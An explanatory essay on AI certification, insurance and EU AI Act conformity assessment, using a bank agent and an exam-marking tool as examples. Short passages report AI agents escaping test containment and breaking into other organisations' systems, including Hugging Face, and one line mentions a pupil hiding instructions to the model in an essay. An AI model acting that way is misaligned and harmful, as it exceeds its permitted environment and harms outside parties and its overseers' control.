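AIUC also sells insurance against harm caused by agents. The argument for combining certification with insurance is that an insurer loses money if it certifies a dangerous agent, so it has an incentive to test honestly that an ordinary certifier lacks. This argument is good if AIUC bears the losses. If another insurer pays the claims on policies AIUC arranges, AIUC can earn fees from certificates and policies while bearing little of the cost of a mistake. A buyer should ask who pays claims and what the policy excludes.

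Agents that share a model are also harder to insure because they can fail together. If an insurer covers 500 agents, each with an independent 1% chance of a claim in a year, it can expect about five claims a year and will see more than 12 only about once in 500 years. If all 500 agents depend on one model and fail together, the average is still five claims a year, but the insurer receives 500 claims at once about every hundred years. The insurer may cap or exclude such losses, which would leave customers without cover in the worst case.

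AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering on 19 October 2026. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1 for AI agents. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The offering is still in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects the full launch in early 2027.

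Combining an accountant's examination with tests of the agent makes sense because the accountant can show whether controls worked over several months, and the tests can show whether the agent still misbehaves. The partners also have a commercial interest in the arrangement. AICPA represents accountants who would sell the work, and AIUC sells certificates and insurance. KPMG, which advertises its certificate, has joined AIUC's consortium. These interests are a reason to read the test results before relying on the word "independent", though they don't make the evidence false.

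### A certified company with a harmful chatbot

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had gained ISO/IEC 42001 certification. In 2026 it disclosed that its models had nevertheless entered other organisations' systems during tests. The certificate could still have been valid, because the auditors had examined how the company managed AI and had not guaranteed that its models would stay within the environments it set for them.

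The same could happen to the bank. Suppose it gets its certificate in March. In June, a newspaper reports that the agent has been telling borrowers that one missed payment won't affect their credit record. Some of them skipped a payment and were later refused a mortgage. This could have happened in at least three ways without anyone lying to the certifier.

A bank's ISO 42001 certification covered the fraud-detection models at its head office but not its AI agent. In its press release, the bank said only that it was "ISO 42001 certified", and readers assumed that this included the agent.

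**The bank followed a sound process that can conform to the standard, but the result was poor.** It assessed the risk, decided that up to 3% of answers about debt could be wrong, tested the agent and measured an error rate of 2%. Managers reviewed the result and approved the launch. The standard doesn't set a maximum error rate. If 500 borrowers a week ask about their debts, about ten will get a wrong answer.

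The version the bank tested before March gave correct answers. In May, after the audit, the supplier replaced the model, and a manager in a hurry skipped the required tests. The next surveillance audit was ten months away, and even then the auditor might not include the control requiring those tests in her sample.

A buyer cannot tell these cases apart from the certificate alone. Before connecting its own customers to the bank's agent, a business partner should ask for:

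- the full certificate and the statement of applicability, to see whether they cover this agent;
- the latest audit report, with every failure the auditor found and how the bank corrected it;
- test results for the partner's intended use, with the pass mark and the reason for it;
- the version that the bank tested, the version now running, and every important change in between;
- incidents and complaints since the last audit, and the conditions that would make the bank restrict the agent.

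AIUC recommends that an assurance record include the date and scope of tests, open findings, triggers for reassessment and whether the system's approval is still in force. Public registries can help partners check the approval status. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added AIUC-1 certification to its STAR registry in June. But a current certificate does not replace recent test results, and if a bank refuses to share any of these documents, its partner has a reason to run its own tests. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also does not establish compliance with the EU AI Act, which has its own standards and procedures.

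### Do certificates reduce harm?

Certifiers promise large benefits. NSAI, for example, advertises that certification ensures companies systematically identify and reduce ethical, security and fairness problems. No certificate from an ANAB-accredited certifier has yet run its full three years, so researchers cannot yet have measured the harm caused by the AI systems of companies holding one over a whole certification cycle.

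Even when the data exist, a simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies could mislead, because careful companies may be more willing to get certified. Suppose careful companies have two AI incidents a year, careless ones have six, and certification changes neither number. If 80% of certified companies are careful and only 40% of uncertified ones are, certified companies would average 2.8 incidents a year and the others 4.4, so certification would appear to cut incidents by more than a third.

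Researchers have faced the same problem with older management standards. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) used a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies to match those that adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with similar ones that had not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and average pay grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not. Matching accounts for differences that researchers can observe, such as size and industry, but not for all others. For example, ambitious managers might have sought certification and also increased sales without it.

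The study is mildly encouraging about management standards, but its results are weakest on injuries, where the improvement was small and didn't show up in the total cost. Because injuries are harm to other people, they are closer to the question about AI than higher sales, which benefit the company that pays for the certificate.

ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, has attracted sharper criticism. *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (Boiral, 2007) studied nine certified organisations in Canada and found much ceremonial behaviour, in which people produced the documents auditors wanted but changed little in their daily work. Researchers call this symbolic adoption. It would be easy to do with AI, since a bank could hold its review meetings and file the minutes while its specialists went on approving repayment plans without reading them.

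There is also evidence in favour of the standard. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) analysed more than 3,000 American facilities and found that those certified to ISO 14001 complied better with clean-air law, after correcting statistically for the fact that facilities chose whether to join. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that certified facilities that implemented the standard well performed better environmentally than those that implemented it badly. These findings are compatible with Boiral's, because certification may help on average even if many certificate holders do little. A buyer can't tell from the certificate which kind of company it is dealing with.

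I would expect the gap between paper and practice to be at least as wide for AI.

 

A borrower who gets bad advice from an AI agent may never find out, whereas regulators can measure factory emissions and injured workers file insurance claims. Managers therefore get less warning that their controls aren't being applied in practice, and researchers have fewer incidents to count. Incident reports under the EU AI Act will help a little once the rules for high-risk systems apply, though certified companies could look worse in them simply because they monitor their systems more closely.

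Testing the agents directly would avoid that problem. Researchers could pose as customers, hold the same 300 conversations with the agents of 20 certified banks and 20 similar uncertified ones, and have experts mark the answers without knowing which bank gave them. This comparison would not show whether certification had made the banks careful or careful banks had sought certification. To find out, the researchers would have to test the same agents before and after each bank's first audit.

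## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The bank can run its agent without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate if its partners don't insist on one, but companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to complete a conformity assessment. In this procedure, a provider shows that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale. The EU already uses this method for lifts, toys and medical devices. Lawmakers set out what a product must achieve, standards bodies work out the technical details, and the manufacturer adds the CE mark once the product has been checked. For many AI systems, the company that made the system will do this check itself.

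Suppose a vendor wants to sell exam boards a tool that marks essays in school-leaving exams. The tool runs on a rented language model and will mark 200,000 essays a year.

### Which systems are high-risk

Some AI systems are high-risk because of the product they belong to. Software that looks for tumours in scans generally falls into this group, because EU law treats it as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Others are high-risk because of their use. Annex III of the Act lists uses in eight areas:

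- biometrics, such as identifying people by their faces;
- critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply;
- education, including admissions, marking and watching for cheats;
- employment, including CV ranking;
- essential services, including credit scoring and welfare benefits;
- policing;
- migration, asylum and border control;
- courts and elections.

The exam tool is on the list because it evaluates what pupils have learned. The bank's agent is harder to classify because answering questions about fees isn't on the list, but assessing creditworthiness is, and drafting a repayment plan may come close to assessing creditworthiness. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Commission issued draft guidelines on classification around the time of the July 2026 amendment.

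A provider can claim that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it only sorts scanned answer sheets by subject. The provider must then write down its reasoning before the sale and register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, shortened the database entry but kept the duty to register. This improves on New York's bias audit law, under which employers leave no record when they decide that the law doesn't apply to them. However, the EU requirements still don't reach a provider that decides its system was never on the list.

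### From risk management to the CE mark

A high-risk system must meet seven requirements, in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act.

| Requirement | What it could mean for the exam tool |
|---|---|
| Risk management | The vendor looks for foreseeable harms, such as low marks for pupils writing in a second language, and reduces them |
| Data governance | The essays used for training and testing resemble those of the pupils who will sit the exam |
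| Technical documentation | A file shows how the vendor built and tested the tool |
| Logging | The tool records which version marked each essay |
| Information for deployers | Exam boards receive instructions that state the tool's accuracy and known limits |
| Human oversight | An examiner can overrule a mark or stop the tool |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | A pupil can't raise her mark by hiding instructions to the model in her essay |

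The vendor starts with risk management, since the risks it finds determine what it has to test. It must set its measures and thresholds before testing. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure, so the vendor chooses its own. It might require the tool to come within one grade of the mark agreed by two senior examiners for 95% of essays.

The vendor next needs a technical file. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for it. The vendor can't describe how another company trained the model it rents, so under the amended Act the two companies must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the vendor will get. The vendor also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures and responsibilities for matters such as design, testing, data and incidents.

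The vendor's own staff then carry out the assessment, which the Act calls internal control. They check that the quality management system meets the Act's requirements, that the file shows the tool does too, and that the vendor's development process and monitoring plan match the file.

If the tool meets the requirements, the vendor signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking legal responsibility for the tool. It adds the CE mark, in digital form for software, and registers itself and the tool in the EU database. It must keep the declaration and the technical file for ten years. An exam board that is a public authority must also register its use of the tool.

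A later change to the system can require a new assessment. Replacing the language model normally would, unless the vendor had planned for that change and covered it in the original assessment. Vendors therefore have a reason to describe their planned changes broadly.

The CE mark on the tool is the vendor's own statement, and an authority may not look at the evidence behind it until something goes wrong. A head teacher who sees the mark could easily assume that an outsider has tested the tool.

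### When an outsider has to check

A notified body is an outside assessor that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. Whether a provider needs one depends on the type of system.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Exam marking, hiring, credit scoring and other listed uses outside biometrics | The provider |
| Biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission |
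| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

For a tumour detector, the notified body that examines the medical device also checks the AI requirements, so the manufacturer goes through one procedure. Some other product laws let a manufacturer avoid using a notified body if it follows harmonised standards. The amendment keeps this option for products containing high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer also follows standards or specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Machinery is leaving this system, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the separate machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

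The Act requires outside assessment for a face scanner but not for a tool that could decide who gets into university. According to the original Act's preamble, lawmakers limited outside assessment at first because certifiers had experience with product safety but little with other AI risks. That concern about capacity was reasonable, but it doesn't make self-assessment any stronger as evidence.

The capacity of assessment bodies is still a concern. Bodies already approved for medical devices and similar products may assess AI under a temporary arrangement, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A body that applies on the last day will have about six months to gain approval before the duties for products begin.

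Notified bodies can also miss serious problems. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with unauthorised industrial silicone. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, made eight announced visits between 1998 and 2008 but never inspected the implants. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty under the rules of the time to make surprise visits or examine devices. The AI Act goes somewhat further by requiring a notified body to run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the provider's.

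### Harmonised standards

The requirements in the table are broad, and a vendor could spend months arguing about what "appropriate" accuracy means. Harmonised standards are supposed to settle such questions. As the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the process has three stages:

1. The Commission sends a formal request to the European standards organisations. For AI these are CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies.
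2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Commission officials attend as observers and may not dictate the technical content.
3. The Commission checks each finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

Once a harmonised standard is cited in the Official Journal of the European Union, providers who follow it are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. An authority can still challenge a particular product, but it must show what is wrong. Providers may also prove compliance without following the standard. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

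Work on the standards has been slow. The committee was set up in June 2021, and the Commission made its first request in May 2023. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced EN 18286, on quality management systems, as the first standard to support the Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it gained legal force on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal.

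The exam vendor can therefore use EN 18286 to show that its procedures comply. The standard does not cover the accuracy of its marks or its handling of risks to pupils, which need other standards from the planned series. A maker of face scanners also cannot use EN 18286 alone to avoid assessment by a notified body.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity, although it also covers management systems. The Commission considered the standard for this role and ruled it unsuitable because its concept of risk and overall objective differ from the Act's. ISO's management standards treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's objectives, so a vendor could reasonably rank late results and lost contracts as its top risks. The Act defines risk by the likelihood and severity of harm, including harm to fundamental rights, so a pupil's loss of a university place should rank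 at the top even if the vendor loses nothing. A certified company may be able to reuse much of its paperwork, but it has to review it against the Act's objective and concept of risk.

### Why the deadlines moved

The Act's duties for listed high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment published nine days before that date postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

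The European Parliament and Council justify the delay by noting that standards and guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements the Act needs. They argue that starting on time would have raised companies' costs too much. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the remaining standards are late again. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the amendment for a broad pause. The amendment also added bans, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

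The delay makes pupils, job applicants and borrowers wait longer for protection from systems already in use. The EU's data protection authorities, whom lawmakers consulted, raised concerns about it in January 2026. Providers can legally comply without a harmonised standard. The exam vendor could have tested its tool, written its file and explained its reasoning without one. But it would have had to guess what authorities would accept, and some countries had no authority to ask. The missing authorities seem to me a better reason for delay than the missing standards, because the requirements protect few people if nobody supervises compliance.

 

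The treatment of older systems is harder to defend. If the vendor sells one copy of its tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk requirements. It has to comply once it significantly changes the design, or by 2 August 2030 if the tool is for public authorities, which would include many exam boards. A hiring tool for private employers has no final date. AI products change often, so the exception may not last long for most of them, but it gives vendors a reason to rush sales before the deadline and delay improvements after it.

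### Does following a standard show that a system is safe?

The case for relying on standards rests on three assumptions, each of which can fail separately: the standard captures the legal duty, the provider follows the standard, and following it protects people.

A future accuracy standard might require 95% of marks to be within one grade of the examiners'. The exam tool would pass with 97%, leaving 6,000 of its 200,000 marks wrong by more than one grade. If 10,000 of the essays came from pupils writing in a second language and the tool got 12% of those wrong, they would account for 1,200 of the errors. The error rate for everyone else would be about 2.5%, so the tool would be almost five times as likely to misjudge a second-language pupil. An equally precise and testable standard could protect these pupils better by applying the 95% threshold to each group separately. The tool would fail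 that standard, because only 88% of second-language pupils' marks would be within one grade.

People have long disputed who should choose between them. The European Ombudsman observed in *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* that CEN and CENELEC would have to make both technical choices and "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the inquiry, argued that a few large companies dominate the work and that the public can't find out whom the experts represent.

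The Commission replied that the work needs industry's technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards. It cited a March 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee's experts. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because an "independent" expert could be a consultant with corporate clients, and a headcount doesn't show who writes the text. The Commission couldn't check the experts' affiliations, since the committee's online platform lists only the national standards body that appointed each one. Some rights groups do take part, and the European Commission (2025) wrote in an earlier letter that they were far more involved than in standards for other product safety laws. But taking part is expensive. The European trade union confederation receives an average of €366,000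 a year from the EU for all its work on standards.

The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to her case page, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*. Two days later her office published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Under a 2024 court ruling, the public has a right to see standards once the Commission has cited them, but the Commission holds that this right doesn't extend to drafts and minutes. A teachers' union, for example, can therefore insist on reading a standard only after the committee has made its choices.

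Technical experts are well placed to decide how to measure a gap between groups of pupils, but deciding how large a gap to tolerate is a political question, because the answer determines who bears the errors. If the standard doesn't set a limit, the vendor chooses one instead of elected politicians. The Commission could set a limit through "common specifications", its own substitute for a standard, but it told the Ombudsman that it had no current plans to write any. In the meantime, an exam regulator could publish a limit and make meeting it a condition of buying any such tool.

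For most listed uses, the only evidence for the second step, that the provider follows the standard, is the provider's own declaration. Its staff may skip the tests on second-language essays as exam season approaches and still sign the declaration. The penalties for a breach are large, but they deter providers only if an authority is likely to check the technical file. The cheapest remedy is for authorities to pick some registered tools at random, request their technical files and repeat part of the testing.

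A provider may follow every requirement and still not protect people, as England's exam regulator, Ofqual, found in 2020. After exams were cancelled in the pandemic, Ofqual used a statistical model to adjust teachers' estimated grades. It published a detailed technical report, which found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against particular groups. The model kept national results in line with earlier years, as Ofqual had designed it to do. It also lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades for A-levels, the main school-leaving exams, partly on the basis of each school's past results. After four days of protest, the government dropped the model. The fault was in the model's purpose, so checking the model against its design would not have revealed it.

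Nobody can yet measure how well the AI Act's standards protect people, because the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Following a cited standard will be fair evidence that a provider took recognised steps, but it won't show whether a particular output is correct. For example, a pupil who wants to know whether an AI tool marked her essay properly will still need an examiner to read it.

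### General-purpose models and the first investigations

The general-purpose language model inside the exam tool needs no conformity assessment, declaration or CE mark before release. Its developer has documentation duties and, if the model poses systemic risk, safety and incident-reporting duties. The Commission supervises the developer directly. According to the amendment's preamble, the code of practice for these models does not give a presumption of conformity, so a developer that signs it has a weaker legal position than a vendor that follows a cited standard.

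The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint outside experts to do so, and order the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw it from the market, or impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The amendment extends the Commission's supervision to many AI systems that a company builds on its own model. If the developer of a language model sold an exam tool built on it, the Commission's AI Office would supervise that tool, while a national authority would supervise a start-up that rented the same model. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect premises, seal records, appoint outside auditors and impose daily penalties on companies that don't cooperate. It can also accept a company's promises and make them binding, which is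 not possible under the White House Accord.

OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first to face these enforcement powers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), based on a Bloomberg report, said on 6 December that formal investigations into the AI agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other organisations could begin as early as that month. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies to its questions and had not found that either company broke the law. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups want EU leaders to back full enforcement.

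A case could depend on the Act's research exemption, which some lawyers think covers the companies' tests, as Constantin reported. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies meant to keep their agents in closed environments, but the agents reached other people's computers. If the exemption depends on what the developer intended, a developer could escape liability under the Act because its agents got out through a containment failure. If it depends on the effect on outsiders, developers will have to treat containment as a legal duty from the first test.
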